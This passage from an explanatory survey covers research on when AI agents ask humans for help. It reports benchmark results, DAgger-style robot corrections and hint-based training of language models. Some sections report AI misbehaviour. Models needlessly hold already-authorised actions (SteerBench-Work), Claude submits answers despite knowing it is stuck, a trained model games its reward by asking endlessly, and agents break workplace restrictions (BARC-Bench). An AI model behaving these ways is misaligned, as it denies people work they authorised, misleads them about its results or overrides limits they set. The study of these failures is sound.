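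Ask-F1 measures how well an agent targets its questions but not how much the answers matter, because it weights every question and every blocker equally. In the checkout example, the threshold for asking depended on what a mistake would cost the shop, but under Ask-F1 an agent gets as much credit for settling a date format as for preventing a wrong price.

### The first results

The table shows the first four models that Trinh and colleagues tested. The pass rate (pass@3) is the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

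| Model | Pass rate with all details | Pass rate when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
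| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Part of the collapse comes from the test's design, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent had a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four blockers independently, it would resolve all four in 14 percent of attempts and would have a 36 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude's pass rate on SQL. A model can notice most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks, and the same is probably true of real work with several gaps.

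The two GPT models simply asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per SQL task, but these tasks had four blockers on average, so it could have resolved only about a quarter of them even if every question had been perfect.

All four models resolved fewer than half of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution without noticing the gap. A database of schools or patients has its own definitions, so a missing one is easier to notice.

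### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error, and each model family showed a distinct pattern.

The GPT models usually acted on a false belief without any sign of doubt. In one case, according to the documentation, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the working database. GPT-5.4 took the request's mention of stable economic conditions to refer to this column and based its query on it. Giving these models a way to ask changed little, because they rarely noticed anything to ask about.

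Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than other models to notice a problem and then do nothing useful about it. It explored at length, using up to five times as much text as other models, but often did not run the decisive query. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 45 percent of Claude's "alignment failures", the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure comes from only 20 SQL runs, so it is better read as an illustration of the pattern than as a reliable estimate of its frequency.

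Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, at 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Help did make it more likely to act. Without the tool for asking questions, 56 percent of its errors in using other tools were failures to take the critical step. With it, only 18 percent were, and most of the remaining errors were wrong actions.

These patterns need different fixes. Setting a model to ask at lower levels of uncertainty might help when it is already unsure, but will do little when it is confident and wrong.

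### Scores by December 2026

Newer models do much better. Trinh and colleagues keep a public leaderboard, and the table gives a selection of its entries from December 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 |
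| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |

The scores appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task, not Ask-F1. Most of them correspond to a whole number of passes out of 300, and GPT-5.3-Codex's 4.3 is close to its earlier pass rates but far below its Ask-F1. Each of the top three scores has a margin of error of just over four points, so their order could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 in this table, but in the first results it scored 24 percent on the two kinds of task combined. That difference is too large to be chance, so the test or its settings probably changed, and only scores within the same table are comparable. In this table, the best Claude model scores twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

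The first four models solved between 77 and 87 percent of the tasks when they had every detail. If the tasks are still about as hard, the best systems now do roughly as well with incomplete instructions as those models did with complete ones. But the pass rate doesn't penalize questions, so a system could reach 80 percent while asking far more than a busy person would tolerate. It also counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, whereas someone who has assigned a job usually wants the first attempt to work.

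A newer test suggests models are still poor at judging which facts matter. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knew facts the models lacked. Some of those facts changed the best plan, while others were worded similarly but made no difference. The models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not. A person answering the models' questions would have spent much of their time on details that could not affect the plan.

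### The effect of instructions

How often a model asks also depends on the software around it, which provides its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex solved 7 percent of the tasks and Claude Code 3 percent, although both have a built-in way to ask the user. Some of these tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code, when many of the blockers appear.

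The researchers then added the ask_human tool and rewrote the instructions. Codex did best when told that it must ask, that it would fail if it didn't, and that it must not infer answers from existing code. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its pass rate rose to 53 percent. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only about one more question than before, and its pass rate was 12 percent. Its highest pass rate with any wording they tried was 15 percent.

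Claude Code's original instructions let it skip a question if it thought the existing code contained the answer, and it often did so. Removing this permission raised its pass rate by about a fifth but made no difference to Codex.

Codex's improvement means GPT-5.5 could find many gaps it had been passing over, so its default score reflects its instructions as much as its abilities. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so telling an agent to ask is always appropriate there. On a job with complete instructions, the same order could make the agent ask many needless questions, and a pass rate on HiL-Bench would not reveal this.

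### Training a model to ask

Training can build the habit of asking into the model itself. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. They did not use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end of a task gives little guidance about individual questions. They split it into two parts:

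- **For each question:** +0.3 if it targets a blocker, or −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a blocker already resolved.
- **At the end of the task:** the share of blockers for which the agent asked a relevant question.

On a task with five blockers, an agent that finds four of them with five questions scores 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. If it takes 50 questions to find the same four, it scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, which is worse than asking nothing.

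These numbers also determine how much weight the person's time gets. With five blockers, a question that hits a new one gains 0.3 at once and 0.2 at the end, and a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above one in six. That threshold may suit a model that asks too little, but someone whose time is especially valuable would want a higher one.

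The training used 120 tasks of each kind, with 30 more held back for testing. Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that pass rates also rose. Training only on SQL tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

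The transfer is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of things that are often missing from databases. But both kinds of task used the same simulated expert and the same sort of blocker, so the model could also have learned what this expert rewards, such as narrow questions about one detail at a time. With only thirty test tasks of each kind, a single task also moves the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

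### When a request pays too well

A poorly chosen reward can teach a model to do nothing but ask. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. In one test, toy blocks hide an object, and the model should ask the user to move them before it names the object. Other tests use blurred photographs, unfinished sketches and videos that have not yet reached the important moment.

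The 22 models in the study, which are older than those on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, correctly identified about 80 percent of the objects when they had a clear view. When they had to ask for that view, they rarely did, and their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower. For hidden objects, accuracy fell from 98 percent to 8 percent. Larger models were not consistently better.

Some models asked for help without distinguishing useful requests from useless ones. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests on the list of options with useless ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch. Three models then made far fewer requests, but one made more, choosing a request in 49 percent of cases instead of 37. It had apparently been avoiding the option "I do not know", so judging it by how often it asked would have overstated its ability to seek help.

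De Min and colleagues then trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount, r, for a valid request. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its average reward is p for answering and r for asking. It should therefore ask when p is below r, a threshold like the one in the checkout example. If r is 0.75, the model should answer once it is 75 percent sure. If r is 1, it can never do better by answering.

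The table shows how one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, performed on videos of objects changing state, which De Min and colleagues had not used in training.

| Training | Requests per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 12.4% |
| Request pays 0.75 | 1.7 | 55.6% |
| Request pays 1 | 18.6 | 5.4% |

When a request earned the same reward as a correct answer, the model usually kept asking and seldom answered. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did not fail this way under the same reward. It made 3.7 requests per case, and its average accuracy across all seven kinds of test rose from 4.5 percent before training to 40.7 percent after.

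The HiL-Bench reward avoids this problem because it gives credit only once for each blocker. After an agent has found them all, every further question lowers the reward.

### Asking an expert the agent has never met

This kind of training lets a model practise with the same expert it will have in the test. In YRC-Bench, the test by Danesh and colleagues, the agent has to settle on a rule for when to ask for help before it has encountered the expert or the tasks that require one. The agents are programs that navigate mazes, play video games or control a simulated robot arm, and the experts are programs that do the unfamiliar tasks well.

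Danesh and colleagues choose the rule for when to ask by running a simulation on familiar tasks. The trained agent acts as the expert, and a weaker, less trained version acts as the agent that needs help. They test each candidate rule, such as asking whenever confidence is below a certain level, and keep the one that does best. The simulation requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they could not make it realistic enough.

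In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, even the most successful methods came first in only three. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, was one of the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Rules based on the agent's confidence did better than a trained detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. This is discouraging because the proofs about mentors require a detector that never errs.

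Danesh and colleagues also tested what was limiting performance. Choosing among the same rules with full knowledge of the real test made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal had already led to good choices among those rules. Performance rose substantially in 10 environments when they used rules that a learning program had developed by practising with the real expert on the real tasks. This means there are better rules that can't be expressed as a simple threshold.

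The practised rules worked better in 15 environments when they used the scene and not only signals from inside the agent. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop a usable sense of its own uncertainty. A language model might develop one, since its training covers far more than one game, but the GPT models' results on HiL-Bench are a reason to doubt it.

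### Stopping when the work is already authorised

HiL-Bench and YRC-Bench mostly expose agents that fail to get help they need. An agent can also stop to ask for approval it already has. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 descriptions of the moment before an agent takes an action such as sending a payment or changing a live system. The agent should proceed in 56 of them and hold the action for review in the other 50. Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, asking each one about every case five times and taking the majority answer.

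The models held authorised work 28.1 percent of the time (471 needless stops) and allowed unsafe work 1.0 percent of the time (15 unsafe approvals).

Many of the cases come in pairs based on public scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal check has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. In the matching case, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and the fairness of the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations still held it. In another case, modelled on a dispute over the Apple Card, an increase in a customer's credit limit had passed its fairness checks, but no combination approved it.

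The imbalance remains under several changes to the analysis. The figures are 19.4 and 1.25 percent when cases with an unintended automatic risk warning are excluded, and 41.1 and 0.36 percent when the majority view of three human raters replaces the benchmark's own labels. The comparison with famous scandals is less robust. Models scored 98.5 percent on the scandals and 63.8 percent on their harmless counterparts, but that gap shrinks from 35 points to about four under the human raters' labels.

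The instructions may also explain some of the needless stops. Every model was given the same prompt, which told it to ask when an action was "external, destructive, sensitive, costly", among other things. A debt notice is external and sensitive even after it has passed every check, so a model that held one back may have been following the prompt. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings.

On HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 resolved 23 percent of the blockers in SQL tasks because it asked so little, but on SteerBench-Work it needlessly stopped about 27 percent of authorised actions, or 30 percent with more reasoning. These results are compatible because SteerBench-Work gives the model the evidence and prompts it to decide whether to go ahead, while on HiL-Bench the model has to detect, unprompted and mid-task, that there is a decision to make. Making the model more or less cautious overall would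 not fix both problems.

The same difference makes the 1.0 percent figure a poor guide to how safely agents work. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave agents 110 harmless office requests in simulated workplaces, where the agents had to find the relevant restrictions in the records or infer them. On 27.3 percent of the tasks, the safest model, GPT-6 Astra, broke a restriction in at least one of five attempts. It therefore did so in at least 5.5 percent of all attempts, even if it never failed twice on the same task.

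### What a simulated expert leaves out

Simulated people are easier for agents to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The models volunteered more information at the start than the people did, behaved more alike and objected less when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably.

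Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate in a simulated shop varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with results from people in four countries, the simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African-American English.

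The biggest omission from these tests may be incomplete answers. In Zhou's study, 19 people acted as the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user. If an agent needed four facts and each went missing independently at these rates, it would get all four 11 percent of the time from people and 75 percent of the time from the simulation. People might do better when answering a precise question, but an agent still has to check whether a reply contains what it asked for. It has no reason to learn this from HiL-Bench, where a relevant question normally gets a complete and correct answer.

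For the same reason, an agent trained on HiL-Bench can safely believe every answer it gets. If a real manager misremembered the discount rule, such an agent would confidently build the wrong checkout. To avoid this, it would need to notice that the answer contradicts the code or last month's orders, and then ask again without wasting the manager's time.

The simulated expert also replies at once, so the agent never has to decide whether to continue with other work, make a provisional choice or withdraw the question while it waits. Wang and colleagues showed that such decisions affect when an agent should ask. Ask-F1 lowers the agent's score for asking too much, but the simulated expert answers the fiftieth question as well as the first, whereas an irritated person may give shorter answers or stop reading. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in YRC-Bench, which treats the burden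 of help as fixed even though in practice it varies with the situation.

Finally, every blocker has an answer, and the expert always knows it. When an agent asks about something else, it learns from the reply "irrelevant question" that the matter won't affect the result, a valuable hint that no colleague could reliably give. The shop's manager might instead say that they don't know, that the finance department decides, or that nobody has thought about it yet. The agent would then have to find someone else to ask, proceed on a stated assumption or leave that part of the work undone. HiL-Bench does not test whether it can choose sensibly among these options.

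## Experiments in learning from demonstrations, corrections and hints

HiL-Bench and similar tests score an agent on its current task. An expert's time is better used if the agent also learns from the help and needs less of it next time. Researchers have studied this mainly with robots, which learn from people's demonstrations and corrections. More recently, they have tried it with language models, which can learn from hints on problems they have never solved.

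### How copying goes wrong

In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a program records an expert doing the task and trains the agent to choose the same action in each recorded state. But the agent's own actions determine which states it reaches. A driving agent that drifts slightly towards the edge of the road reaches a position the expert never showed it. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the recorded states.

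Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The agent's expected extra penalty can then be as high as T²ε. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the largest total possible. It is this high because the agent has roughly a 1 percent chance of leaving the expert's path at each of the 100 steps, and leaving it can spoil up to 100 steps.

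Typical losses are smaller than this limit but can still be serious. Ross and colleagues cite a problem in which an agent predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as a clue. An agent that errs 1 percent of the time when it sees the correct previous item can err about 29 percent of the time when it has to rely on its own previous predictions.

They also observed the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. More laps from the person did not make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The agent that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped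 from a distance and so never showed how to get free.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states the agent itself reaches.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recordings.
2. The agent attempts the task while a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
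4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the agent and returns to step 2.

After a number of rounds, the developers keep the version that performs best in a separate check.

The main term in DAgger's bound is uTε, where ε is the agent's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover almost immediately, u is about 1 and the expected extra loss is about 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, instead of 100. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as high as 100, and the bound is no better than the one for copying. DAgger therefore does not protect against the irreversible mistakes that the proofs about mentors deal with. An error rate of 0.01 may also be harder to achieve, since the agent must handle a wider variety of states.

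In the kart game, the DAgger controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Each round was one lap, with about 1,000 steering decisions at five per second. Fifteen rounds took about 15,000 answers from the person, or 50 minutes of steering at the game's normal speed. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger used 5,000 answers in each of 20 rounds. A planning program can easily give that many answers, but a person answering five times a second would need more than five and a half hours.

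The answers can also be poor. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how a vehicle responds. But in step 3, the person may be turning a wheel that has no effect on the car. Some versions of DAgger instead switch control at random between the person and the agent, which can feel like a delay in the controls. People may overcorrect in response, and the agent then learns from the overcorrections.

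### Taking over only when necessary

In human-gated DAgger, a method by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the agent drive and takes full control when the car seems to be entering a dangerous position. The person steers back to safety, keeping control for as long as they want, and presses a button to return it to the agent. The agent trains on the original demonstrations and on these recoveries.

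Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each agent started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated agent learned faster and more steadily than agents trained with DAgger or by copying alone. The DAgger agent's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had control less often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay was making the person's answers worse. In the last round, the human-gated agent received fewer than 2,000 new actions because it rarely got into trouble.

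The person still has to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where an expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. One person could hardly watch a whole fleet this closely.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to call for help, based on whether its current state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several versions of the robot's policy, trained on different samples of the data, choose conflicting actions. It counts as risky if a separate model estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. The risk estimate lets the robot call for help in familiar but delicate situations, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth, which a test for novelty alone would miss.

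The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask, and the program sets both thresholds from the states the robot has already visited. With a budget of 1 percent, for instance, the thresholds single out the most novel 1 percent and the riskiest 1 percent of those states. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of takeovers × (steps lost in switching + steps under human control per takeover).

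Suppose each switch to human control and back burdens the supervisor as much as 20 steps of controlling the robot. Ten takeovers of 5 steps each have a burden of 10 × (20 + 5) = 250. Two takeovers of 25 steps each have a burden of 2 × (20 + 25) = 90, even though the supervisor controls the robot for 50 steps in both cases. The robot therefore applies a stricter test before it takes control back than before it asks for help, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

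Ten people tried the method by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, the people did 58 percent better at their own task and the robots did 80 percent better at theirs. The study was small, but it measured how much interruptions disrupt people's other work.

### Improving on the person's corrections

All these methods train the robot to imitate, so awkward or slow corrections limit how well it can perform. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and a program trained to recognise success from camera images rewards it each time it completes the task. The operator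 takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or reaches a state it can't recover from. The robot learns from these corrections, but it also tries its own variations and keeps what earns the reward.

For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with human-gated DAgger, an imitation method. Both methods had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows success rates over 100 trials for six of the tasks.

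| Task | Hours of training | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Attaching a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Across the twelve tasks, training took about two hours on average, and imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time. HIL-SERL's robots never failed in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. They were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

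The operator needed to take over less often as training went on, and no longer had to by the end on the tasks that Luo and colleagues tracked. The hours in the table include the robot's own practice and computing time, so the operator was in control for fewer hours than listed, though someone still had to supervise.

The robot needed corrections for some tasks but not others. When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 percent for the memory card and zero for the dashboard part, but stayed at 100 percent for flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every trial of all three tasks.

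Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, especially early in training. These takeovers lead the robot to overestimate how good its position was beforehand, because the reward came from the person's skill.

*UniIntervene* (2026) describes a system in which a program does some of the intervening. On five other tasks with a real robot arm, the system needed 57 percent less human intervention than HIL-SERL. Its average success was also 8.6 percent higher, so HIL-SERL must have failed some of those trials. *UniIntervene++* (2026), the successor to UniIntervene, also automates part of the help but keeps a human override for safety.

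### Practice in cafés, homes and factories

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a related approach to longer jobs. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language, such as "make me an espresso", into movements of two robot arms. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and a method called RECAP then improves it on a particular job.

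1. The robot attempts the job many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second model learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to succeed from any given moment.
3. The program marks an action as positive if it led to enough progress compared with that prediction, and as negative otherwise. It marks every human correction as positive.
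4. The robot's model trains on all the data, including the failures, along with these marks. When the robot works, it receives the mark "positive" as part of its instructions and so favours the actions that went with it.

RECAP more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour and the number of varied laundry items it folded, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. It also cut failures roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

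Only some of the tasks used human takeovers. For assembling boxes, the robots did two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with an operator ready to intervene, which doubled the number of boxes per hour. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised the number folded per hour by 50 percent. In another test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, brought its success rate to 97 percent. Because the tasks also differ in difficulty, we can't tell from these results how much the takeovers contributed to the improvement with boxes.

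Amin and colleagues use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They note that intervening disrupts the robot's work, that even expert operators are inconsistent, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. People also judged the robot's attempts and reset the scene between attempts.

### When the correction is no better

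Marking every correction as positive assumes that the person always improves on the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and intervened when they thought it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, which suggests they recognised trouble fairly well. But their actions were better than the ones the robot would have taken in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient when taking over than when demonstrating the task from the beginning.

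If the espresso robot's operators were no better than this, 30 to 48 of every 100 corrections marked as positive would show an action that did not improve on the robot's own. The harm might still be limited, because the operators may have been more skilled and because the robot also learns from its own attempts, which an agent that only imitates does not do.

Several recent methods give human corrections less weight. *Q-OIL* uses them as soft guidance, and *OHP-RL* (2026) treats them as signs of what the person prefers instead of as examples to copy. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human takeovers of humanoid robots vary in quality. Humanoids are especially hard to take over smoothly because the robot can jerk if its pose doesn't match the operator's when control switches between them.

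### Why a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves

Language models face a different difficulty when they learn by reinforcement. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the attempt's line of reasoning more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An attempt with an advantage of zero does not change the model.

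Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all eight fail. The average reward is 0, so each attempt's advantage, its reward minus the average, is 0 − 0 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Now suppose the model gets the first lines of a correct solution and two of its next eight attempts succeed.

| | Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
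|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No hint** | 0 of 8 | 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| **With a hint** | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Training now strengthens the reasoning in the two correct attempts and weakens the reasoning in the other six.

The hint can give the model a useful signal much sooner than repeated attempts without it. If the model's chance of solving the problem is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8 percent chance of containing a success. The model would need about 125 groups, on average, to get its first useful signal. If the hint raises the chance to one in four per attempt, about 90 percent of groups contain a success.

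In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried several alternatives to hints. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its choices increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Adding easier problems reduced performance on the hard ones, because training mostly improved what the model could already do. The model solved 13.6 percent of the hard problems in a single attempt after training on them alone, but only 2.2 percent after training on a mix that included about 1,000 easy problems.

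### Hints from stored solutions

Qu and colleagues' alternative, also called POPE, takes hints from solutions people have already written. For each hard problem, a program tries openings of the solution of different lengths and keeps the shortest that lets the model succeed at least once. If none works, it uses an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model receives this text with an instruction to continue from it. It trains on every hard problem both with and without the hint, and learns only from what it writes itself.

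The experiments used a small, four-billion-parameter model and problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The table shows the share of problems the model solved without hints after different kinds of training. Problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, served as a separate test.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
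| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, adding hints for the hard ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Copying complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

The model kept the skill without the hints. On hard problems alone, training with hints raised the share it solved within 16 attempts by almost ten percentage points. The model had practised on these same problems, however, so the gain of nearly seven points on the competition is better evidence that it learned something general.

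Ordinary training on hard problems also worked better than the zero-signal argument implies. The untrained model solved 7.4 percent of them within 16 attempts, so some were probably very difficult for it rather than impossible, and training can learn from an occasional lucky success. Hints made the largest difference when the training mix included easy problems, raising single-attempt success from 2.2 to 14.0 percent.

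Copying the full human solutions left the model worse at the competition than it had been before any training, although the same solutions were useful as a starting point. The solutions were correct, but people write mathematics in a very different style from the long, exploratory reasoning that such models use. Qu and colleagues think that copying that style disrupted the model's own way of working.

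Qu and colleagues also investigated how a skill learned with hints carries over to problems without them. Models of this kind often go back over earlier steps, so a model given a hint may rework the beginning of the problem and learn how to reach the point where the hint ends. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer back to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

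People may not have to write the solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its opening lines from correct attempts that a model produced earlier, perhaps with a lot of computing, and the gains again carry over to problems without the added lines. This works only for problems that the model has solved at least once. Hints of either kind may also fail when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because it cannot use a good opening. Qu and colleagues suggest that such problems may require training directly on the expert's material, despite the damage this did in these experiments.

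### Turning loose advice into a plan

An agent may need help that no one has written down. Wang, He and Lu (2026) studied this in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, using a system called AHCE in the video game Minecraft. Their agent might try to mine stone with its bare hands, which is impossible in the game. Even with the right tool, it might wander over the surface looking for stone because it doesn't know that digging down is the best way to find it. An experienced player can correct either mistake with one sentence of advice.

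The system uses a fixed rule to decide when to ask for help, but it learned how to ask. A step of the plan fails if it takes too long, and the agent calls a person after more than three failures in a row. A language model then questions the person, follows up on vague or incomplete answers and writes a corrected plan, which is added to the instructions for the model that plans the agent's actions. The questioning model was trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions that require several pieces of information from text. This training involved neither people nor Minecraft, and the model first questioned a human expert during the test.

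Ten people with experience of the game served as experts, each on all 15 tasks. For comparison, the researchers tested the agent without help and with a simpler system that showed the expert the agent's record of actions and used the reply unchanged. The table gives success rates and the average time the expert spent on each task.

| System | Medium tasks | Expert's time | Hard tasks | Expert's time |
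|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Expert reads the record | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
| AHCE, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 57 s | 78% | 122 s |
| AHCE, 32 billion parameters | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

Most of the improvement came from having an expert, since even the simple system raised success on hard tasks from 10 to 68 percent. Better questions mainly saved time. On hard tasks, the larger version of AHCE needed about a quarter as much of the expert's time as the simple system and succeeded more often. The difference between AHCE's two versions, at 78 and 82 percent, is less certain. If the 15 tasks were split evenly into three levels, each success rate rests on about 50 trials, so the two rates differ by only two trials.

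When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, letting it fail three times instead of once before asking for help cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30 percent to about 10. Allowing more failures than that made the success rate drop sharply, probably because the agent had got into situations it could no longer escape. Making a wooden sword was easier, and the agent could fail five times before asking and still succeed every time.

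On the pickaxe task, the expert's time never fell below about 50 to 60 seconds, however long the agent tried by itself. HIL-SERL's robots eventually needed no takeovers, because the corrections were part of their training. AHCE uses the advice only for the current task, and Wang, He and Lu removed the agent's memory of past successes to keep the test fair. The agent would therefore have to ask a person again the next time it attempted the pickaxe task.

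### People, programs and stored solutions

The word "expert" covers very different sources of help in these experiments.

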